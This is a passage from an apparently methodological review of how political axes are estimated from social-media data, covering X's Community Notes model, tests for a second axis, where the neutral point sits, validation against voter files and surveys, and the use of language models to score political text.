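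| Number of axes | Error on hidden ratings | Squared error removed, compared with no axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 41% |

The second axis clearly helps, and the third adds almost nothing. These figures come from a smaller set of 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced its June data with a shorter release before the comparison was finished. On the June data, the error was 0.3759 with no axis, 0.2936 with one and 0.2784 with two. The second axis also helped in each of five random choices of which ratings to hide.

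To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the ratings among the same pairs of raters and notes and fitted two axes to the result. The second axis no longer improved predictions, but the two axes still divided the variance in note positions 50/50, because neither has an advantage when both are fitting noise. The real data divided 57/43. The 43% share doesn't by itself show that the second axis is strong, since noise produces an even larger share. The hidden ratings support only two axes, yet fitting three to the real data gave them similar shares of 36%, 33% and 31%.

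The test averages the error on the hidden ratings over all raters, so it can miss a divide that matters to only a few of them. If Japanese raters disagreed along a separate axis, adding that axis might barely lower the overall error. The result is best read as evidence of at least two axes for the whole pool of raters.

### Predicting ratings on COVID and Ukraine

A second axis that predicts hidden ratings might still not be a viewpoint. It could record what a note is about, or how controversial it is. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this with the two topics furthest out on the second axis, COVID and vaccines, and Russia and Ukraine:

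1. They removed all ratings of notes on both topics and fitted the model to 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics, including elections, guns, climate and scams.
2. They froze the raters' positions.
3. For each removed topic, they used half of its ratings to find the notes' positions.
4. They predicted the other half.

| Topic | Error with intercepts only | With one axis | With two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
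| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Russia and Ukraine | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics the second axis helped more than the first, and shuffling the raters' positions on the second axis eliminated the improvement. So people's ratings of notes about guns or elections help predict how they will rate a note about vaccines, even when their position on the first axis is already known. The subject of the note can't explain this, because the raters' positions came entirely from notes on other subjects. Controversy can't explain it either, because the model has to predict which raters will like a note, not just that raters will disagree.

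This is stronger evidence than most ideology axes have, because the model predicts judgements on specific claims about subjects that were not in its training data. But it shows only that raters differ in some second, lasting way.

### Why the name "institutional trust" is uncertain

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. They base the second name mainly on the topics of the notes. Notes on COVID and Ukraine are on average furthest from zero on the second axis, while notes on immigration and cryptocurrency are closest to it. The name is a reasonable guess, because immigration splits raters by party more than any other topic, while vaccines also divide people by whether they trust scientific authorities.

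This interpretation is still a guess based on ten topics, and keywords assigned only 21% of the notes to those topics. Views on Ukraine might depend on attitudes to Russia or to military spending, and the topics would fall in the same order either way. Disagreement about Ukraine also runs at 43° to the first axis, and disagreement about Israel and Gaza at 49°, so neither axis alone describes either topic.

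The transfer test doesn't establish whether the second axis was named correctly, because the second axis it used may not be the named one. In a comparison of the two fits, the second axis from the eight topics had an absolute correlation of 0.26 with both the named second axis and the first axis. The two axes in the smaller fit were almost equally strong, so the data barely determine their directions. The test therefore supports placing raters in a two-dimensional space, but it doesn't show which direction in that space represents trust.

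They cite two further findings in support of the name. The first is that note authors tend to write notes that match their own position on the second axis, with a correlation of 0.358. This would be true of almost any lasting viewpoint, so it gives little support to this particular name. The second is stronger support. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's single axis partly aligned with hostility to elites in several countries, as one would expect if the model were combining two divides into one number.

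Other explanations of the second axis remain possible. Raters' positions on it are related to how generous they are and to the square of their position on the first axis. The relation to the square would suggest a divide between the centre and the extremes, or the kind of curve that a single left-right line can produce in a second axis. But among raters with at least 50 ratings, generosity and the square together account for only 9.6% of the variation on the second axis. The groups that X assigns by region, country or language account for 7.1%, so some of the axis may be geographical. A survey could ask raters directly about institutions, but X doesn't publish which account belongs to which rater.

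### The fall in publication from 71.5% to 11.7%

Andreou and Sirivianos then asked what happens to notes that unite left and right but divide people on the second axis. They took the 20% of notes closest to zero on the first axis, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them into five groups by distance from zero on the second. X published 71.5% of the notes in the group nearest zero and 11.7% of those in the group furthest from it.

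Without the minimum number of ratings, the figures are 45.8% and 2.7%. The ratio is much larger because notes far out on the second axis get about half as many ratings as those near zero, and X doesn't publish notes that few people have rated.

The paper cautions against concluding that the missing second axis causes the fall. The notes that X rarely published also have low intercepts in the two-axis model, so a rule based on that model's intercepts wouldn't publish them either. Some may be less helpful. The one-axis model loses only the information that people at one end of the second axis approve of these notes, so they look like uncontroversial notes that nobody much likes.

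Suppose a note gets the same ratings from left and right, but only raters at one end of the second axis approve of it. If those raters are half of the total, the note's average rating is 0.5. With μ at 0.5, its intercept is 0 whether the model has one axis or two, so X doesn't publish it.

The number of axes matters when most raters are on the same side of a second divide. If 95 of 100 raters are at the approving end of that divide, and they are spread evenly across left and right, a one-axis model gives the note an intercept of 0.45, which is enough to publish it. A two-axis model would place the note towards the approving end of the second axis and give it an intercept of 0. So along any divide that the model leaves out, the system still works like the majority rule it replaced. This example is hypothetical, and Andreou and Sirivianos did not count how many published notes fit it.

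They leave open what X should do. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either axis would be looser. X now publishes only 0.45% of the notes that divide left from right but unite people on the second axis, and the looser rule would let many of them through.

### Moving the neutral point

Even if one axis were enough, the ratings would not determine where its zero lies. Shifting the zero can change which note is better. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show this with two notes and three raters. They simplify the model to

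rating = note's quality + rater's position × note's position

and treat ratings as scores that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Note A has a quality of 0.8 and a position of −1, on the left. Note B has a quality of 0.6 and a position of +1, on the right. The raters are at −0.5, 0 and 2. Now move zero one unit to the right, which subtracts 1 from every rater's position:

| Rater's position | Position after the move | Rating of A | Rating of B |
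|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

The ratings stay the same if A's quality becomes −0.2 and B's becomes 1.6. For the third rater, A's rating was 0.8 + 2 × (−1) = −1.2 before the move, and it is −0.2 + 1 × (−1) = −1.2 afterwards. The other ratings are also unchanged. But B, which was the worse note before the move, is now much better than A.

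In general, moving zero by some amount adds that amount times the note's position to the note's quality. A and B tie when zero moves by only 0.1, and any larger move to the right puts B ahead. This happens because a note's "quality" in this model is the rating that a person at zero would give it, since the product term is zero for that person. Choosing the zero therefore means choosing whose opinion counts as unbiased. Flipping or stretching the axis does not change the ranking.

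No program can recover the true ranking from ratings alone, because the ratings are the same whether A or B is better.

### Why the penalties pull zero towards the average rater

X's program nonetheless returns a single answer, and the penalties choose it. Call the shift γ. The penalty on rater positions is smallest when the raters are centred on zero, so it pulls γ towards the average rater. The penalty on note intercepts is smallest when the estimated qualities are small, which normally pulls γ back towards the true neutral point. With weights λᵤ and λ_q on the two penalties, the program minimises

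λᵤ × sum of (rater's position − γ)² + λ_q × sum of (note's quality + γ × note's position)²

If quality is unrelated to position, setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = average rater's position / (1 + κρV)

Here κ is λ_q / λᵤ, ρ is the number of notes per rater, and V is the average squared position of the notes. The denominator is always above 1, so zero lies between the true neutral point and the average rater. If κ, ρ and V are all 1, it lies exactly halfway. The full theorem of Gamba and colleagues has one more term, because the program can also stretch the raters' positions while shrinking the notes', but the conclusion is still that the model finds the right ranking for every possible set of notes only if the raters are neutral on average.

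Suppose the raters in the example, whose average position is 0.5, pulled zero halfway to that average. Moving zero by 0.25 makes A's quality 0.55 and B's 0.85, so B, the weaker note, scores higher because the raters lean toward its side. Each rater counts once in the penalty, however many notes they rate. Many new members from one side could therefore move zero even if they rated few notes.

The theorem assumes that ratings follow the formula exactly, without noise, that the penalties are very small, that notes are centred on zero, and that their quality is unrelated to their position. Gamba and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations with 101 raters and 100 notes. With noisy ratings, the model's zero still followed the average rater. When the average rater was at 2, the zero was 0.72 to 0.78 from the true neutral point, compared with a predicted 0.80. The zero also followed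 the average rater when ratings were limited to "helpful" or "not helpful". But when the researchers generated ratings by closeness instead of products, the model failed to recover quality even with a neutral pool. They did not test the theorem on real notes, where nobody knows the true neutral point.

X's heavier penalty on intercepts makes κ equal to 5, which weakens the pull of the average rater. But if quality and position are related, a heavy penalty pulls zero to the point where estimated quality has no relation to position, rather than to the true neutral point. If one side's notes were better on average, the program would tend to move zero until the sides looked equal, which would hide the difference.

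Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes on the two sides of X's axis reach publication at about the same rate. The penalties may partly explain this, so it isn't good evidence that the two sides' notes are equally sound. Counting published notes by the politics of the person corrected also has problems, because left-leaning users seem to delete corrected posts more often. Among posts still online in the United States that had attracted at least one proposed note, X had published notes on 12.9% of those from right-leaning accounts and 8.3% of those from left-leaning ones. Adjusting for estimated deletion rates narrows the gap to 15.6% against 11.8%, and left-leaning users who follow politics closely may delete even more than the estimate assumes.

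The best defence of Community Notes is that moving zero hardly affects notes near the middle. A note at exactly 0 keeps the same quality score wherever zero goes, and X does not publish notes whose position is 0.5 or more from zero. But if zero moved by 0.25, the quality score of a note at 0.4 would rise by 0.1, a quarter of the 0.40 required for publication. Gamba and colleagues suggest that outside information could settle where zero belongs, such as notes that experts have already judged, or whether a note cites sources. Expert examples would fix zero at the experts' own viewpoint, so someone would still have to choose whose opinion counts.

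### X's axis in 13 countries

X fits the base model to ratings from all countries together, so the same line has to serve everywhere. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether it matches politics in 13 countries. Because X keeps raters' accounts secret, they used the authors of the posts that the notes correct. They placed these authors on calibrated left-right and anti-elite scales, based on the members of parliament they follow, and asked how well an author's position predicts which side of zero the notes on their posts fall. They also tried the first axis of the follows, without calibration. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is guessing):

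| Country | First axis of follows | Left-right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Across the 13 countries, the first axis of follows has an average AUC of about 0.81, so X's axis tracks the main political divide in each country reasonably well. This is useful evidence because, unlike in the "Who to follow" study, one side of the comparison comes from ratings of notes and the other from follows.

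That divide is not always left against right. In Argentina the anti-elite scale predicts the notes far better than the left-right scale, and in Brazil neither scale does as well as the raw axis of follows. Labelling X's axis "left-right" because that works in the United States would be wrong for Argentina. The American row doesn't help in choosing a label, because with only two parties all three columns have to agree.

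Notes on right-wing posts are negative in all 13 countries, even though the sign is arbitrary and one would expect it to vary between countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to raters who judge notes from more than one country. About 60% of people who rated a Japanese note had also rated an American one, while only 7% of those who rated an American note had rated a Japanese one. These shared raters put the countries on a common axis. If Gamba and colleagues are right about where zero goes, the countries also share a neutral point in the base model, and the many American raters in the pool help to set it for the other countries.

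The comparison tests only which side of the axis notes fall on. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress are negative and about 95% of those on posts by Democrats are positive, but neither figure shows whether a more extreme position means a more extreme opinion. A check on 109 American news outlets comes somewhat closer to testing that. The outlets' left-right ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that rates media bias, had a correlation of 0.744 with the average position of the contributors who cited them in notes.

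### Before and after the bridging rule

The axis also depends on how people rate, which the system's rules can change. Twitter replaced its majority rule with the bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022 and told contributors in a banner. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared English-language notes from the eight months before the change with those from the seven months after. They fitted the same model to both periods, though Twitter used it only in the second.

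Raters and notes formed two clear clusters on the axis in the earlier period and less distinct ones in the later period. The average note intercept hardly changed. Bertani and colleagues also examined who rated whom, without using the model. They divided contributors into two camps so that as few ratings as possible were misfits, meaning disapproval within a camp or approval across camps. Their alignment score is 0 if there are as many misfits as when the approvals and disapprovals are shuffled, and 1 if there are none. It fell from 0.740 to 0.649, so misfits rose from 26% to 35% of the shuffled level. The share of negative relationships also rose, from 32% to 39%, so contributors disagreed more often but less along a single divide.

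The study can't separate the algorithm's effect from other changes in those months. The number of people submitting ratings doubled, although the results were similar among contributors active in both periods. The news is a more plausible alternative explanation. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and Ukraine is one of the topics that Andreou and Sirivianos found furthest out on their second axis. A surge of notes about the war might have made ratings look less divided on a single axis even if nobody had changed how they rate. Comparing only notes on subjects that were common in both periods would help to rule this out.

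The change may not have produced better notes, either. Bertani and colleagues had independent people judge 80 random notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Before contributors can write notes, they also have to build up a record of ratings that match the final verdict on a note, so a rating may be partly a forecast of what other people will decide. Bertani and colleagues suggest that "Not Helpful" is an easier way to match the verdict, since a rater can point to an obvious flaw without checking the sources, and that this could explain the rise in negative ratings. They caution against reading positions on the axis as direct measures of political ideology, because the positions come from rating behaviour and may capture other kinds of disagreement.

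## Tests that can tell the readings apart

A psychological test can be called a test of social intelligence, but its scores may have little to do with social intelligence. Construct validity is the question of whether a score measures what it is named after. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two requirements. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validation), and it should agree less well with measures of different things (discriminant validation). They cite a social intelligence test that failed because its parts agreed less well with one another than with parts of a test of general mental alertness.

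The measures also have to come from different methods. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The 0.74 probably came more from how children rate classmates they like than from any link between courtesy and honesty.

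Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, where two very similar methods agree, to validity, where two very different methods agree. The correlation of 0.91 that Rao and colleagues found between retweet-based and follow-based scores is closer to reliability, because both scores come from how people interact with political accounts on Twitter.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading of the axis | Agreement with issue opinions inside one party | Order of users when popularity is held constant | Order of users with other seed accounts, countries or years | Behaviour outside the network |
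|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Clear | Hardly changes | Stable for people whose views are stable | Predicts choices that split a party, such as primaries |
| Party and setting | Weak | Hardly changes | Changes when the parties or their disputes change | Predicts party registration and little else |
| Popularity and network position | Weak, unless social circles share opinions | Changes a lot | Changes when audiences change | Predicts little once you know a person's party |
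| Nothing until matched | Unknown until tested | Unknown until tested | May match a different outside scale each time | Unknown until tested |

The reading in the last row can also be tested, because it predicts that results from one embedding won't carry over to the next. In the French data, for example, the first axis matched left-right in one dataset and attitudes to Europe in another.

The most useful test in the table checks whether positions on the axis agree with people's issue opinions within one party, because ideology and party loyalty predict different results there. It is also the most expensive, since it requires a survey. The next best test uses choices that split a party.

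### Running the tests

The direct test compares axis scores with survey answers on policy within each party. If the true correlation within a party is 0.2, a sample of about 200 members of that party gives an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.1, the same chance requires nearly 800 members.

The survey should also measure how attached people are to their party and how closely they follow politics, because the score may track either of these more closely than policy views. If, among Democrats, the score correlates at 0.3 with policy answers and at 0.5 with party attachment, it tracks party loyalty better than policy views, provided the survey measures both about equally well.

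One way to hold popularity constant is to score every user twice, once from the famous accounts they follow and once from the obscure ones, and compare the two rankings within each party. The rankings will differ somewhat by chance because each uses fewer accounts than the original, and splitting the accounts at random shows by how much. If the rankings from random halves correlate at 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between the famous and obscure halves would mean that popularity has little effect on the order, while 0.3 would mean that it has a large effect. The test leaves out people who follow only famous accounts, who are often the least interested in politics. Comparing the real network with random networks that keep each account's number of links is an alternative that includes everyone.

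One easy test is to change the seed accounts (the politicians or outlets used to fit the axis). *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), a study of the 2020 US election, gave each user one score from the media they shared and another from the politicians they shared, and recalculated both every month and every quarter. Comparing scores like these shows whether the order of users depends on the type of account or the date. The researcher has to compare the same users each time and match the sign and scale of the scores first. Replacing the politicians with groups that campaign on a single issue, such as guns or abortion, would be a harder test than using a second list of Democrats and Republicans, which is only a small change.

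If scores change from one year to the next, the researcher needs to survey the same people in both years to find out whether their opinions changed too. Across countries there are no shared users to compare, so the researcher needs to check which outside scale the axis matches in each country.

Behaviour outside the network is a useful test only if it divides people of the same party. A vote for Biden over Trump fits both the ideology reading and the party reading, whereas a donation to Bernie Sanders rather than Hillary Clinton in the 2016 primaries is some evidence of a Democrat's ideology. Gaughan made this kind of comparison between British Conservatives who endorsed Truss and those who endorsed Sunak. The behaviour should also come after the follows, because people who donate to a campaign may then follow the candidate. State averages are a poor substitute because they can match election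 results closely even if the scores don't distinguish between Democrats in the same state.

### Labels built from the same follows

All these tests fail if the labels come from the data that produced the axis. *Understanding Political Polarization via Jointly Modeling Users, Connections and Multimodal Contents* (2022) labelled Twitter users by counting how many left-leaning and right-leaning accounts they followed. It excluded prominent politicians, whom people may follow because they are famous, and scored only users who followed at least five accounts from either side. These labels are fine for some purposes, but they can't validate an embedding of follows. A political reporter who follows six left-leaning accounts and one right-leaning account gets a left-wing label, and an embedding of the same follows also puts the reporter on the left, whatever the reporter believes.

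Using different accounts for the labels and the embedding removes the exact overlap but, as with the labels for X's "Who to follow" embedding, it doesn't make the methods independent.

A less obvious leak can occur when a language model with web access is asked to judge a user's posts, because it may also look at the accounts the user follows. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only X usernames and asked for the users' age, gender, class and politics. They also created test accounts, half of which followed news outlets, commentators and celebrities that matched the account's assigned politics. Models were generally more accurate on the accounts that followed others. Only 27 test accounts remained after X suspended the rest, so the difference may be due to chance, but for a text-only measure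 it is still safer to supply the text and turn off web access.

### Surveys linked to accounts

Surveys are the only common source of labels that record opinions directly. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) explains that the Pew Research Center surveys a nationally representative panel, then links the answers to the Twitter accounts that participants provide. Other researchers start from accounts and look for their owners in voter records. The same study notes that high-quality data of either kind are too expensive for many researchers.

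Samples that link survey answers to accounts also shrink over time. Alizadeh and colleagues reused a 2018 survey with 1,901 valid Twitter accounts, of which 1,384 were still active under the same name when they ran their analysis. People who keep an account for years and agree to share it are probably more engaged than most. Respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, so the survey records self-described politics and can't test ideology in the strict sense.

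### What a million voter records can settle

American voter files list registered voters by name and address, and in many states by party. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 Twitter users to these files, keeping only people whose combination of first name, last name and city was unique in both the Twitter data and the voter files. They scored users by correspondence analysis. The seed accounts were members of Congress, senior members of the executive branch and political organisations such as the two parties' national committees. They fitted the analysis on 50,000 random users who followed at least ten of these accounts. The scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

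They found that 90% of Democrats scored below −0.35 and 90% of Republicans scored above 0.04.

Whatever the score measures, there is a cut-off with 90% of Democrats below it, so it must be compared with the cut-off that has 90% of Republicans above it. If the scores followed a standard bell curve and had nothing to do with party, 90% of Democrats would be below about 1.28 and 90% of Republicans above about −1.28, so the two ranges would overlap almost completely. In the real data, these ranges don't overlap. In a group with equal numbers of each party, at least 90% of the people below −0.35 would be Democrats.

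This shows that the axis can separate the parties among ordinary users, as Barberá's match with Ohio's voter file had suggested. *Exploring the Ideological Nature of Journalists' Social Networks on Twitter* (2017) had found the same kind of clear division among about 12,000 politically active users, in what it called an informal evaluation. The new sample is far larger.

The result does not show whether the score measures belief. Shuffling the scores at random among the Democrats, so that a socialist could get a centrist's score, would still leave 90% of them below −0.35. The cut-offs therefore contain no information about the order within a party. We would learn more about belief from the policy views of even a few thousand of these users than from matching another million voters.

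The party labels are also uncertain. Only 30 states and Washington, D.C. record a party when voters register. Elsewhere the labels come from a commercial model, and Brown and colleagues imputed the party of voters who still had no label from their age, gender, race and precinct's 2020 vote. Tested on people whose party was known, the imputation was right 73.4% of the time. Random errors in the labels would make the parties look less separate than they are. But if people follow their local representatives whatever their own politics, labels guessed from precinct could match the accounts they follow without reflecting those politics. The sample is also not typical, since only 38% of it were women, compared with 47% of Twitter users in a Pew survey.

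Brown and colleagues used the cut-offs to classify the accounts that each voter followed as Democratic or Republican. The score suits this use because the classification is about party. Other studies are less careful to separate party from ideology. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), for example, compared follow-based scores with party figures from exit polls and used "political ideology" and "political affiliation" interchangeably. The voter-file result supports calling the score a measure of political affiliation, but not of political ideology.

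### Placing users by their own text

A language model can place what people write on an ideological scale without seeing whom they follow. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) asked models to rate each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if it wasn't political, and then averaged the ratings. For 98 US senators, with 100 tweets each, the averages from the best models correlated highly with roll-call scores, both overall and within each party. Text is therefore a promising benchmark, because most of the alternatives are weakest within parties.

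Newer models do well too. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 18 British party manifestos. Its scores correlated at 0.977 with expert ratings on economic policy and 0.952 on social policy. On 36 speeches in the European Parliament, its scores correlated at 0.947 with ratings by crowd workers. When the model was given only the names of two European parties at a time and picked the more right-wing one, the resulting scale correlated at 0.844, on average, with expert placements.

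The last figure may measure memory rather than reading. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the expert scores were public before the models were trained, so the models may have memorized them. The same may be true of the manifestos, which date from 1987 to 2010. Posts by unknown users carry less of this risk because nobody has published scores for them.

In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) used three models to score every sentence of the manifestos for the 2024 European elections on environmental protection and climate change. They compared the average scores for 25 parties with the 2024 Chapel Hill expert survey. The models ordered the parties much as the experts did but consistently rated them as greener. Corti and Siraj think this is because manifestos contain promises, while experts also judge what parties do.

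Models often rank parties correctly but misjudge how much each one emphasises an issue. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven models how much Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various issues, without giving them the manifestos. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, against 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, against 37.9% for giving the same answer every time.

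Reading the text doesn't remove the problem, because language models' ratings bunch around a few numbers, as Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. One model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 on a nine-point scale for negativity. Asking which of two texts is more extreme worked better than asking for a rating, and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked better still. For an ideology axis, it is safer to compare the order of users than their scores.

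Tests on ordinary people mostly check whether someone leans left or right, not how far. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 identified the leaning of 98% of statements in a set of paired left and right examples, but only 84.5% of statements based on a Pew survey of Harris and Trump supporters. When Alizadeh and colleagues compared models' predictions with the 2018 survey answers, the predictions were least accurate for political orientation out of the four traits. The models were older ones, GPT-4o and o3, and had to find the posts themselves.

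### Language models follow party cues too

A text-based measure of ideology does not depend on follows, but it may still measure party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos. They asked four models whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration, first without a party name and then with each of four party names. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" answer 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" answer 17.2 points more likely. The names of the two centrist parties also shifted the models' answers, although they had not shifted human coders' answers in the original experiment.

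*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models changed their judgement of a sentence when only the politician's name changed, and that using invented names reduced this inconsistency. Corti and Siraj told their models to ignore party, but a line above each batch of sentences named the party. Some of the agreement with experts may therefore come from what the models already knew about the parties. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the scoring without that line.

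Removing names is not enough to hide an ordinary user's party, because much of what people write hints at it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked models to guess whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats. From posts outside politics, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5, helped by words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction inside a language model that encodes partisan identity and affects the text the model writes. A model asked for someone's ideology could therefore base its answer partly on their party, and the answer would agree well with an axis that also measured party.

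The same weakness shows up in voting advice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared the parties a model recommended to German voters with those picked by a formula based on expert ratings of the parties. When the two differed, the model had usually chosen a different party from the same ideological bloc.

As precautions, the researcher can remove names and party labels, ask about one policy at a time instead of "left or right", and have the model compare two users of the same party. The researcher can then check the model's order within each party against survey answers from a few hundred people. If the two match, the researcher can use the model on the many users who never took a survey, though only on those who write about policy.

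### A procedure for an unnamed axis

Someone whose axis has no label, or a label they have reason to doubt, can run the checks that take minutes first and the slower ones last.

1. Find out how the axis was made: which accounts went in, whether the model had intercepts, which link rule it used and who chose the sign. If nearly all the accounts belong to politicians from two parties, expect a party axis.
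2. Correlate positions with follower counts, activity, language, region and the date each account joined. This needs no political labels and catches the most embarrassing mistakes.
3. Check that the axis improves predictions on held-out data, and that the improvement disappears when the data are shuffled.
4. Refit the embedding on random halves of the users, then with other seed accounts and another year. Compare the order of the same users within each group. An order that changes between random halves is mostly noise, and no outside label will rescue it.
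5. Trace every political label to its source, and set aside any that someone built from follows, retweets or other links in the same network.
6. Compare the axis with party, using voter records or a survey. A match justifies calling it a party axis.
7. Compare it with policy opinions inside each party, and with party attachment and interest in politics in the same survey. Call it an ideology axis only if it tracks the opinions better than it tracks the others.
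8. If the axis comes from a recommender, remove the direction and see whether the recommendations change. This shows whether the system uses the axis, whatever its name.
9. Write down the name together with the platform, the seed accounts, the date and the last check that the axis passed, so that the next person doesn't apply "ideology" to a score that has only ever been compared with party.
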